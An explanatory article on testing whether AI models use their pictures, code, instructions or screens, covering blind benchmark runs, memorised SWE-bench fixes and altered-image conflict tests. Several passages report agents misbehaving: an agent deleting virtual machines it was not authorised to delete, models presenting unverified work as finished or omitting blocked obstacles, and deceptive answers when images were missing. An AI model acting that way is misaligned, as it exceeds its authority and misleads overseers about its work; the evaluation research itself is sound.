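| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 64% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 33% |
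| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 32% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 54% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 34% |

These counts conflict with the paper's statement that blind accuracy was larger than what the pictures added for every model and benchmark. For Gemini 3 Pro, the pictures added 37 points to a blind score of 32 on MicroVQA, and 40 points to a blind score of 38 on MedXpertQA-MM. The average share kept is about 63% on each of the three benchmarks, so MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM look no easier to answer blind than MMMU-Pro. The published averages cover a fourth model and three more benchmarks, and the counts may come from separate runs, but the paper does not explain the mismatch.

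The broad finding holds despite this. GPT-5.1 scored 44% on MicroVQA without seeing any images, while random guessing among the five options would score 20%.

### Correcting a score for guessing

Examiners have long adjusted multiple-choice marks for lucky guesses, and the same formula works with a blind score. Suppose the picture gives the model the right answer on a share k of the questions. On the rest, the model does as well as it did blind. Its normal score is then

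p = k + (1 − k) × g

and solving for k gives

k = (p − g) / (1 − g)

For GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro, p is 76.0% and g is 829 out of 1,730, or 47.9%, which gives k = 0.281/0.521, about 54%. On MicroVQA, p is 61.5% and g is 456 out of 1,042, or 43.8%, which gives k = 0.177/0.562, about 32%. The ordinary scores are 14.5 points apart and the corrected ones about 22, so the ordinary scores probably understate how much the model's performance differs between the two benchmarks.

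The formula assumes that the questions whose pictures the model can read are neither easier nor harder to guess than the others. If that is wrong, k can be far off. Suppose a model can answer 50 of the 100 questions on a test from the wording alone, and can read 50 of the pictures. If those pictures belong to the 50 guessable questions, p and g are both 50% and k is zero. If they belong to the other 50, p and k are both 100%, although the model reads half the pictures in both cases.

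The toggles show a milder version of this. If always answering "on" scores 95%, an agent that reads the toggles correctly 99% of the time gets k = 0.04/0.05 = 80%. k is below 99% because the agent misreads a few typical toggles that a blind guess would have got right. It is therefore safer to treat k as the share of the gap between the blind score and a perfect score that the agent closed by using the pictures.

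Lucky guesses also raise g, so g overstates the share of questions whose wording gives away the answer. GPT-5.1 scored 43.8% on MicroVQA without the images, and random guessing scores 20%. Correcting for guessing gives (0.438 − 0.2)/0.8, or about 30%. By this estimate, the model could answer about 30% of the questions from the text, and luck accounts for the other 14 percentage points of its score.

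A correct answer without the picture also doesn't show that the model ignores the picture when it has one. A doctor may expect a normal X-ray before opening the file and still look at it. Asadi and colleagues state that they do not claim models never use images. Their blind runs show only that a model can score high on these benchmarks largely without the images.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

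None of the models so far had been specially trained to answer without the images. To test how much such training could help, the researchers used ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. They took Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model that cannot process images, and trained it on 100,000 of the public questions with the X-rays removed. On a private test set, it outscored all the frontier models in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model was released about nine months before the benchmark, so the questions are unlikely to have been in its original training data. The trained model's explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

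The comparison with radiologists doesn't measure skill at reading X-rays. The small model had practised on 100,000 questions from the same source, so it could learn which options tend to be correct after which wordings, while the radiologists had no such practice. But the result shows that a blind score from a model that hasn't practised on similar questions can understate how well a benchmark can be answered without the pictures. This matters for any agent whose developer trained it on tasks resembling its test, because the relevant blind score is the one a blind agent could reach after the same training.

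### Telling the model to guess

People who build benchmarks often look for guessable questions by telling a model that the picture is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this explicit prompt with a silent one, which leaves out the picture without telling the model. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, the silent prompt led to higher scores in 23 subjects, the explicit prompt in 5, and they tied in 2. If the two prompts were equally good and the subjects independent, a split this uneven would occur about once in 1,000 tries.

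The researchers infer that the model works in two different ways, using hidden patterns in the questions when it answers as if it had a picture but not when it is asked to guess. The experiment cannot establish this, because the added sentence changed several things at once. It disclosed that the picture was missing, asked for a guess based on the model's knowledge and asked for a written reason. A fairer comparison would ask for the reason in both versions. The researchers describe their account of the mechanism as inferential.

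Whichever explanation is right, filtering with an explicit request to guess can leave in questions that the model can answer blind. MicroVQA's builders tried to remove language shortcuts this way, and MMMU-Pro's builders filtered out questions that text-only models could solve, yet GPT-5.1 still scored 44% on MicroVQA and 48% on MMMU-Pro blind. It makes sense for a tester to run both wordings and use the higher score.

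### Removing every question that some model got right blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean for cleaning an existing benchmark. Each model under comparison does a silent blind run. The tester deletes every question that any model got right, then scores all the models on the remaining questions with the pictures included. The tester can also train a text model on the benchmark's patterns and delete the questions it can answer, but the researchers skipped this optional step.

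The cleaning left 428 of 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA. The table below shows the paper's scores on all questions and on the remaining ones, along with scores on the deleted ones, derived by subtraction. The models had the pictures throughout.

| Benchmark | Model | All questions | Deleted questions | Remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
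| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 79% | 67.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 84% | 72.8% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 68% | 68.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 74% | 41.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 87% | 52.3% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 75% | 39.1% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 75% | 15.4% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 82% | 23.2% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 76% | 22.1% |

Much of the deletion could be luck. If three models picked independently at random among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions. B-Clean would then delete about half of a benchmark even if every question needed its picture. It actually deleted around 75%, so luck does not explain all of the deletions. A tester could reduce the effect of luck by repeating the blind runs and deleting only the questions that a model gets right every time.

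The questions that remain are also unusually hard, most clearly in MicroVQA. GPT-5.1 missed 586 of its questions blind. The cleaning kept 240 of these and removed the other 346 because one of the Gemini models had answered them. With pictures, GPT-5.1 got about 641 questions right. At most 456 of those were ones it also got right blind, and 37 were among the 240 kept, so at least 148 must come from the 346 removed. GPT-5.1 therefore got at least 43% of the 346 right with pictures, against 15% of the 240. Removing questions because other models had answered them took out ones that GPT-5.1 found much easier than those that were kept.

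Its 15% is below the 20% expected from random choice. This can happen because the remaining questions are atypical cases that all three models got wrong without the picture, so a model that cannot make out the picture and falls back on its prior will nearly always be wrong. The scores of 15% to 23% may therefore mean that the models get little from microscope images, or that the cleaning selected the images that are hardest to interpret. Having microscopists answer the same 240 questions would help show which explanation is right.

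The results on MMMU-Pro are very different. With the picture, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68% on both the deleted questions and the remaining ones, so questions answerable from the wording alone were no easier for it. We would expect this from a model that uses the picture even when it could guess the answer. This is evidence against treating a high blind score as proof that a model ignores the pictures.

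The models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, which the paper emphasizes, but the new margins are small. GPT-5.1 moved ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro by about ten questions on MedXpertQA-MM and fell behind it by about five on MMMU-Pro. GPT-5.1's loss of its eight-point lead on MMMU-Pro is more interesting than which model came out ahead.

The researchers warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute or comparing them with the score of a model that was not used in the cleaning. Such a model would have an advantage, because the cleaning did not remove the questions that only it can guess.

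### Looking for the behaviour inside a model

A blind run cannot show whether a model used a picture it was given. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes a prompt. Their main results come from two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a Qwen3 vision model with 32 billion parameters.

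They first needed examples of answers that had ignored the picture. Nobody can identify those from the answer alone, so as a stand-in they compared the model's responses to each question with and without its picture. They labelled the response with the picture "mirage-like" if both responses gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the response without the picture pointed out that the picture was missing. They left out the unclear cases.

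Next they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the activations. A probe can sometimes predict the label just by recognising the topic, so they reworded each question slightly and trained on pairs of rewordings that concerned the same picture but had received opposite labels. In one set of these tests, which used activations from the network's main pathway, the simplest probe scored 72% to 75% on VQA-RAD and 57% to 68% on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, where chance is 50%. A classifier given only the words of the response scored 59% to 62% on VQA-RAD and 45% to 67% on the other two. The activations thus carry some information beyond the response's words, but with Ovis on MedXpertQA the advantage was about one percentage point.

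A probe that used the difference between the activations with and without the picture did far better, reaching 96% to 97% on VQA-RAD. But this probe needs a blind run of its own, and its success is partly due to how the label was defined. The label depends on how similar the responses with and without the picture are, and the probes generally worked best on activations averaged over the words of the response. Two nearly identical responses should produce similar averages, so the probe may mostly be detecting the similarity that defined the label.

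A deeper problem with the label "mirage-like" is that it also applies to a model that reads an X-ray properly but would have guessed the same diagnosis without it. The probes therefore pick out answers that the picture did not change, which is a larger group than answers the model reached without using the picture.

Ben-Levi and colleagues also suggest that mirages come in two kinds. The model answers from the question's wording when it is rich in clues, but when the wording is sparse, it forms something like a false picture internally and answers from that. They had GPT-5-mini judge which questions a person would need the picture to answer. On VQA-RAD, 98% of the mirage-like responses were to such questions, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. These figures fit the suggestion, but the researchers still call it a hypothesis. Testing it would require altering the activations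 and seeing whether the behaviour changes. For now, a probe of this kind cannot certify a single answer from a working agent, and outsiders could not apply it to a closed model whose activations they cannot read.

### Laboratories' tests with missing inputs

Developers can also train a model to detect that something is missing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with that model, describes training on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible. OpenAI removed important content from users' requests, disabled tools or made them return errors, and rewarded the model for reporting that it could not do the task.

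OpenAI deleted all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. The reasoning version of GPT-5 then gave a deceptive response 9% of the time, compared with 87% for its predecessor, o3. In browsing tasks with broken tools, the rates were 11% for GPT-5 and 61% for o3.

The 9% contrasts with the results of Phantom-0, where GPT-5 was among the models that answered confidently more than 60% of the time on average. The two tests use different questions and judging rules, and Phantom-0 included runs with little or no reasoning. OpenAI's test also closely resembles the training it was meant to check. A low rate on one missing-image test is therefore weak evidence about how the model will behave when an image is missing in another setting.

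Later tests cover agents that lose a tool or a file. In one test, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model is given a task that would normally require a web search, but its search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message does not acknowledge that the tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The text gives only this ratio and not the failure rates, which could have fallen from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%. OpenAI ran the test without the standing instructions that its products use to discourage such omissions.

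Newer models have not improved on every such test. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models released in November 2026 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but on two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Added instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

A model can detect that an input is missing and still fail to report it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes tests with unreliable tools in which GPT-5.6 Sol recognised in its reasoning that the tools were unavailable, but could still present unverified work as finished in its final response. Better detection of missing inputs would not help in such a case, because the model already had the information and left it out of its response.

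An agent can also act on a guess when information is missing. During internal use at OpenAI, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run on a server. The agent could not find the machines' names where it looked. It chose three other machines without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be lost.

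## Withholding the screen, the code or the task from an acting agent

When an agent works without its screen, each mistake changes the situation it faces next, so small losses in accuracy compound over the task. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and one wrong step ruins it. An agent that gets 95% of steps right with the screen finishes about 36% of tasks (0.95²⁰). If it gets 90% right without the screen, it finishes about 12%, a third as many.

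Besides a picture, a tester can withhold other inputs from an agent, such as the files it should work on or the instruction itself. The agent may then recover some of the missing information from other sources, such as the page's text or the record of its earlier actions. The correction for guessing does not carry over well to whole tasks, because the normal run and the blind run soon reach different screens.

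### Removing the screenshots

In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had agents take part in ten psychology experiments through a web browser, as online volunteers do. The agents ran on four inexpensive models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 nano. At each step, a program called Browser-Use gave the model a screenshot and a text list of the page's clickable elements, then turned the model's output into clicks and key presses. The composite score was weighted 15% for finishing the experiment, 35% for accuracy, and 50% for whether the answers showed patterns that people reliably produce.

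The researchers then repeated four experiments without the screenshots, leaving the agent only the page's text and elements. In two of them, the agent had to judge which way dots were moving or recognise pictures it had seen earlier, and the page text did not describe these images. The other two, on phishing emails and moral dilemmas, presented their content as text. If agents used screenshots mainly to read the content, removing them should have sharply lowered scores only in the first two experiments.

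| Experiment | Content | Fall in composite score |
|---|---|---|
| Moving dots | Image | 53% |
| Recognising pictures | Image | 43% |
| Phishing emails | Text | 49% |
| Moral dilemmas | Text | 31% |

Three of the four drops were statistically significant. The phishing score dropped more than the picture-recognition score, even though the agent could still read every email. Fernandez and colleagues conclude that the agents depended on the screenshots, but perhaps to find their way around the page rather than to read its content.

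The composite score cannot separate these uses, because an agent that gets lost on the page loses points for completion, accuracy and human-like patterns. Getting lost was common even with screenshots. Only 167 of the 400 main sessions passed every completion check, and in 191 of the others the agent declared the experiment finished before it was. A program that pressed random valid keys always reached the end. It scored 32.6 out of 100 on the moving dots. With screenshots, three of the four models had lower average scores than that, counting only the sessions that produced enough data to measure.

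The dots experiment also shows that a large fall can occur when the picture never contained the answer. It displays 200 dots for two seconds, some drifting in one direction by three pixels per frame and the rest moving at random. The direction is visible only by comparing frames, because any single frame shows just scattered dots. The agents received one screenshot per step, and a step lasted far longer than a frame. They therefore could not have seen the direction in the screenshots, yet removing the screenshots caused the largest fall of the four.

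One result fits this explanation poorly. In 5 of the 24 sessions with enough data, accuracy rose significantly with the share of dots that moved together. Chance would usually produce one or two such sessions, so some information about the motion may have reached the models by another route. But agents tend to repeat their answers, which makes the statistical test less reliable.

Stronger models might give a clearer contrast between images and text, because removing the pictures lowers a model's performance more if it can read them. The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol once per experiment with screenshots, and it showed all the expected human patterns when recognising pictures, while the four cheaper models averaged 0.235 out of 1.

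### Hiding the button or cropping the screen

A tester can hide only the thing the agent should click, rather than the whole screen. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Agent-ScanKit* with open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that operate phones, websites and desktops, using steps each agent had already got right. They either painted the target black or erased it and filled the gap using the surrounding pixels. In a third version, they kept the target visible but cropped the screen to the quarter that contained it, which changed the target's position and removed most of the layout.

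An agent that finds the target by reading it should do badly in the first two versions and well in the third. An agent that remembers where to click should do the opposite. The table shows the share of steps that stayed right, calculated from the falls that the paper reports:

| Agent | Target painted black | Target erased | Screen cropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Genesis-8B | 93% | 92% | 4% |
| Aguvis-7B | 87% | 98% | 53% |
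| GUI-R1-7B | 84% | 63% | 55% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 50% | 64% | 57% |

OS-Genesis-8B usually clicked the right spot even when the target was not visible, but it almost never found a target that was visible in a new place. On about 96% of the cropped screens, it clicked close to where it had clicked on the full screen. This is strong evidence that it was relying on remembered coordinates.

The other agents are harder to classify. An agent that correctly clicks an erased button may be relying on memory, or it may have worked out what belongs in the gap, as a person could with a familiar toolbar. In the second case, the click still depends on the observation and would change if the toolbar moved. The black patch can also be a clue, which may be why GUI-R1 did much better when the target was painted over than when it was erased. Errors on the cropped screens may partly reflect how unusual those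 screens look. Each version is therefore ambiguous alone, although Cheng and colleagues treat the first two as tests of memory and the third as a test of reasoning. The results are most convincing when they agree, as with OS-Genesis. A tester must also delete the target from any structure the agent receives, or the agent can find the button there.

The researchers also replaced the instruction for the current step with a different one, on steps that involved typing text or opening an app. An agent that follows instructions should then change its action, so a large fall in how often it gives the original answer is a good sign here. GUI-Owl-7B gave the original answer in only 2% of cases, and Aguvis-7B in 93%.

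In a further test, some agents received the step's instruction but no screen. UI-TARS-1.5-7B still declared the task complete in 99% of the cases where that was correct. If the instruction tells the agent to finish, the agent is just following it. But an agent that declares success without needing the screen may also do so after its last click has failed. The 99% figure cannot reveal this error because it covers only cases where the task was complete.

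### Naming the faulty file without the code

Agents that write software work from a repository, a project's collection of files. The best-known test of these agents, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python repositories, according to the research group Epoch AI. The agent receives the code from before the fix and the issue, a report describing the bug.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from 2024 and 2025 only a repository's name and an issue, without the code, and asked which file needed changing. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the path of a file changed in the real fix. OpenAI's o3 was right 76% of the time, although the repositories averaged more than 700 Python files.

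Some issues mention a file, which makes this easy, so the researchers also scored the models on issues that contained no file paths or import statements. They also compared the benchmark with issues from other sources. The averages below are calculated from the scores in the paper's chart.

| Source of the issues | o3 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 70% | 58.5% |
| The rest of SWE-bench | 63% | 56.8% |
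| Mostly newer issues from the same repositories | 50% | 39.0% |
| Seven other popular repositories | 47% | 37.4% |

The chart shows a best score of 56% on all issues from the other repositories, including those that mention a file, but the abstract gives 53%.

Liang and colleagues argue that models have memorised particular problems in the benchmark and have also become unusually familiar with its twelve repositories. The averages support the first explanation more than the second. Moving from old to newer issues within the same repositories lowered the average by about 18 points, while moving to other repositories lowered it by less than a further 2 points. The models may have seen the older issues and their fixes in training, but the newer issues may also concern files that developers added or moved after the models were trained, which would lower the score even without memorised fixes.

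A score of 37% on other repositories is also far above chance, and much of it may reflect useful knowledge. A developer who knows the numerical computing library NumPy can often guess where a bug is without opening the code. The issue may also reveal the file indirectly. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 251 attempted fixes, in which about a third of the issue descriptions contained the complete solution.

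In a more direct test of memory, models were given only the lines of code just before a fix, without the issue describing the bug, and asked to continue. Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one corrected passage exactly in 31.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. But some corrected passages may be short and predictable, and the test had no comparison with newer code to show how often models produce exact matches by ordinary prediction.

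As with the blind picture tests, none of this shows whether an agent ignores the code when it has it. *BenchChecker* (2026), which assesses the credibility of bug-fixing benchmarks, rescored the ten leading entries for SWE-bench Verified on a filtered set of problems. One entry had solved 394 of the original 500 problems (79%) and solved 130 of the 174 left after filtering (75%), so earlier exposure to the problems seems to explain little of its score. The leading entries also consistently failed to fix some bugs whose fixes the models had seen. In 16 of 30 such cases, they failed to find the faulty code, so a model may not recall a fix it has seen.

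OpenAI nevertheless said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding ability, in a statement cited by *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026). According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI's reasons were that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions.

### Replacing the task with "xxxx"

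An agent can read its surroundings well and still not use the instruction. Liu, Lin and colleagues tested for this in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026). They stopped agents partway through tasks and replaced the task description with "xxxx", leaving the earlier actions, the current observation and the list of available actions in place. They told the model in the prompt that it could either act or ask the user a question.

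The experiment used 150 situations in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, 150 in ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments, and 100 in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each model responded ten times to each situation. The table shows how often it acted without asking for the task:

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
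| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |

Models acted more often when the situation made the next step obvious. In ALFWorld, an agent that has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe will probably open the safe. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7% of responses to situations like this, but in only 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or a destination.

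Some of these actions were reasonable guesses. The earlier steps came from runs in which an agent had a task, so they are evidence of what the task was. Opening the safe is also easy to undo. Under the rule for guessing and checking, an agent could open it without asking, but it should not buy something for a user whose request it cannot read.

Models did buy products when the user had stated no goal. In one WebShop case, the previous action had selected grey curtains. Qwen3.5-Plus noted the missing goal, reasoned that grey must be a requirement because otherwise nobody would have clicked it, and bought the curtains. This inference is risky even when the history is genuine, because an agent that had guessed grey would later treat its own guess as evidence of what the user wanted.

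DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted 960 times in WebShop, and in 920 of those cases its response acknowledged that the requirements were missing. A second model judging the responses classified all 920 actions as dependent on the missing details. DeepSeek acted despite acknowledging the gap, much as GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes did when its tools were unavailable.

Liu and colleagues suspected that training contributes to this. Developers often train agents to predict the next action in recorded runs. If a record shows an agent buying curtains after selecting every option, the model can predict the purchase equally well by checking the options against the request or just by learning that purchases follow selections.

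The researchers trained seven open models on such records and measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input as it writes. Attention to the task description generally fell during training, and attention to the current observation rose. Attention alone is weak evidence, because later words can carry information about the task. The researchers also replaced the task with one that made the recorded action wrong, such as asking for a red product when the recorded action selected blue. In most settings, the models repeated the recorded action more often as training went on.

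Having the model restate the task first did not solve the problem. After training on such restatements, Qwen3-8B correctly wrote that two phones belonged in the safe, but then put the one it was holding in a drawer.

The researchers also penalized the model during training when changing the task affected its predictions less than it had before training. With this penalty, Qwen3-8B depended more on the task description, and its average success on unfamiliar kinds of task rose from 42.5% to 47.6%.

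### Robots that succeed without an instruction

A similar problem occurs in vision-language-action models, which use camera images and a written instruction to control robots. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, gave several of these models an empty instruction in LIBERO, a simulated test of robot arms. Each scene in LIBERO's Object set has only one task, while the Goal set uses the same scene for several tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on the stove.

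In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) went further and trained a model without any instructions, just as the text-only model was trained without X-rays. The last row of the table compares it with a model trained and tested with instructions.

| Model | Object, with instruction | Object, without | Goal, with instruction | Goal, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96% | 98% | 12% |
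| GR00T N1.5 | 93% | 70% | 97% | 0% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60% | 94% | 10% |
| π0.5 | 91% | 32% | 93% | 6% |
| LangForce's comparison | 99% | 100% | 97% | 10% |

The model that never received an instruction was almost perfect on the Object set. On the Goal set, it had learned how to move but had no information about which of the ten tasks the user wanted. It succeeded about 10% of the time, roughly what a robot would achieve by picking a task at random and carrying it out well.

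Lian and colleagues explain this with information theory. Let v be what the camera sees, ℓ the instruction and a the action. The information that the instruction and action share, once v is known, has an upper limit:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene. If ten tasks are equally likely, it is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If the scene allows only one task, it is zero, and the action can share no information with the instruction. A robot that reads the instruction will then behave the same as one that ignores it. More trials in such scenes cannot distinguish the two, and more training there won't teach the model to use the instruction.

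The researchers also trained models on varied recordings of real robots and tested them in a simulator that looked different. The model without instructions fitted the recordings fairly well but almost never succeeded in the simulator. Clues in the recorded scenes, such as lighting or background, may have indicated the right action there but not in the simulator.

On the Object set, π0.5's success rate fell to 32% without an instruction, while LangForce's model did no worse after training without one. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that withholding the instruction only at test time can understate how much a model can infer from the scene. An empty instruction may also disrupt a model simply because it is unfamiliar. SmolVLA succeeded in 89% of trials on the Object set with the correct instruction and in none of 500 without one. This shows that SmolVLA needed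 an instruction, but not that it followed the instruction's meaning.

Contradictory instructions test more directly whether a model uses an instruction's meaning. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 trials, compared with 26 of 30 when they told it to do the task. The negated instruction still names the task, so the model may have used those words and missed the "not". When the instruction named a different object, X-VLA completed the original task in 60% to 90% of trials on the Object set. A simple classifier could still identify the type of instruction from the models' internal activity with more than 99% accuracy, so the information was present but the models often did not act on it.

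### Planning around objects that are not there

An agent may also receive a clear instruction and a description of a scene in which the task is impossible. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models plan household tasks in this situation. The model received a task and, in the main experiments, a text list of the objects in the scene. It then had to write the goals for a robot. The researchers either removed an object the task needed or replaced the scene with an unrelated one. In both cases, the right response was to produce no plan.

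They checked how often the output mentioned an object that was no longer there. These are the results for some of the larger models in VirtualHome, a simulated home:

| Model | Needed object removed | Unrelated scene |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without extended reasoning | 39% | 47% |

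The model had the list of objects in plain text, so it could not have made these errors by misreading an image. It probably added the missing objects because it expected the task to involve them. When the researchers removed both the soap and the washing machine from a laundry task, models tended to include the machine in the plan and leave out the soap. When Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned at length, it more often mentioned objects that were not there.

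Rates were much lower in BEHAVIOR, another simulated home, where the instructions described the movements more fully. In its unrelated scenes, GPT-4o mentioned missing objects 10% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. All of these models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

The measure can also misclassify responses. A model that declines a task because there is no phone could be penalized for mentioning the phone. A bad plan can pass if it uses only objects that are present. One model, asked to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom without one, turned on the shower. Another, asked to pick up a cat, noted that there was no cat and set the goal of picking up some clothes. A tester therefore has to check whether the agent declined the task, as well as whether it invented an object.

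Telling a model which objects it had invented reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. In unrelated scenes, this feedback lowered the rate of invented objects from 66% to 25% for Llama-3-8B and from 71% to 42% for Qwen-14B. General advice to stay within the scene lowered the rates only to 59% and 55%. To give the more effective feedback, someone had to compare the plan with the scene first, which the model had failed to do.

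| What the tester withholds | What a fall shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | Success depended on something in the screenshots | Whether the agent read the content or only used the picture to find its way around the page |
| The button to click | Correct clicks depended on seeing the button | Whether the clicks that stayed correct came from the layout or from remembered coordinates |
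| The code, comparing old issues with newer ones | Models can place older bugs more easily from the issue alone | Whether they remember the fixes or just know the older code better, and whether they would read the code if they had it |
| The task description | The agent acts less often without a readable goal | Whether its remaining actions were sensible guesses from the history |
| A robot's instruction | Success depended on having an instruction | Whether the robot followed its meaning or an empty instruction merely disrupted it |
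| An object the task needs | Plans mention the object less often when it is missing | Whether the agent declined the task or used the wrong object instead |

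## Showing the model pictures that contradict what it expects

A blind run shows what a model can answer without its input, but not whether it uses the input when it has it. A conflict test gives better evidence of this by giving the model an observation that contradicts its prior. Suppose a picture shows a dog with five legs, which people can easily count, and the tester asks the model how many legs the dog has. Only "five" matches the picture, and a model that says "four" has given the answer it would give for any dog.

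Wrong answers also help show whether the model looked or guessed. A model that answers "six" probably looked at the legs and miscounted, while one that answers "four" probably relied on its prior. With an ordinary dog, looking and guessing both lead to "four", so the answer doesn't show which the model did. A conflict test also leaves every input in place, so a bad score cannot come from the disruption that a missing picture or an empty instruction may cause.

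### Building a conflict test

The tester picks a familiar object with a well-known number of parts, such as a dog with four legs, and checks that the model gives the usual number for an unaltered picture. The tester then changes that number and leaves the rest of the picture alone. Small numbers work best because models count large groups less reliably, even when there is no usual number. If a model counts 18 lines as 19, the mistake is weak evidence that it relied on the usual number.

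People then have to confirm that they can see the change, preferably after a short look. The question put to the model should be neutral. "How many legs does this animal have?" is better than "Does this dog have four legs?", because the second wording suggests an answer and models tend to say yes.

Finally, the tester records each answer as correct, familiar or otherwise wrong. If most errors match the familiar number, the prior probably caused them, but the tester needs to compare their share with the rate expected by chance. If a question has four options and the familiar number is one of the three wrong ones, random errors would match it a third of the time.

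The changes also need to vary. If every animal in the test has one extra leg, a model can learn to add one to the usual number and score perfectly without counting. A test can guard against this by including unaltered pictures and pictures with parts removed, as well as pictures with parts added.

### Seven kinds of altered image

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, built a benchmark of this sort called VLMBias. They tested five models of the time: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Image generators produced the animals and logos, code produced the other images, and people rejected pictures that were poor or debatable. All five models answered every question about 66 unaltered images correctly. On the main test they averaged 17.05%:

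| Kind of image | Change | Correct | Familiar or expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2% | 94% |
| Logos | A different number of stripes, circles or similar parts | 6% | 93% |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9% | 89% |
| Chess and Chinese chess | One piece missing or replaced | 26% | 68% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2% | 93% |
| Optical illusions | Shapes changed so that the textbook answer is wrong | 51% | 49% |
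| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22% | 43% |

Average accuracy on the animal pictures was 2.12%. The pictures showed 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five, each in three sizes and with two wordings of the question, so each model gave 546 answers. o4-mini got one right, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 got none.

Across all seven kinds, 75.70% of the answers matched the expected value, which accounts for about 91% of the errors. The average accuracy of 17% is, if anything, too high, because roughly half of the illusion images were in their original form, where the textbook answer is right. The models scored 24% on the altered half, and counting only those illusion images would lower the overall average to about 13%.

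The game boards are weaker evidence. A Go board has 19 lines in each direction, and a model can answer "19" for an ordinary board without being able to count them. Its perfect score on unaltered boards therefore doesn't show that it could have counted 18. An inability to count is a much less plausible explanation for wrong answers about a dog's legs.

The patterned grids show that a model's expectation doesn't have to come from training. Vo and colleagues designed the grids from scratch, so that the number of marks follows a regular pattern in every cell but one. When the models miscounted that cell, 56% of their wrong answers were the number that would have fit the pattern. An agent reading a table with one unusual entry could plausibly make the same mistake.

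Asking the models to double-check raised accuracy only from 17.05% to 19.75%. Telling them instead to ignore prior knowledge and answer only from what is visible raised it only to 18.92%. That small gain makes it less likely that the models erred because they took the question to be about dogs in general. Repeating the questions didn't help much either. Over five runs, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave their most frequent answer about 93% of the time, and their stated confidence averaged 91%.

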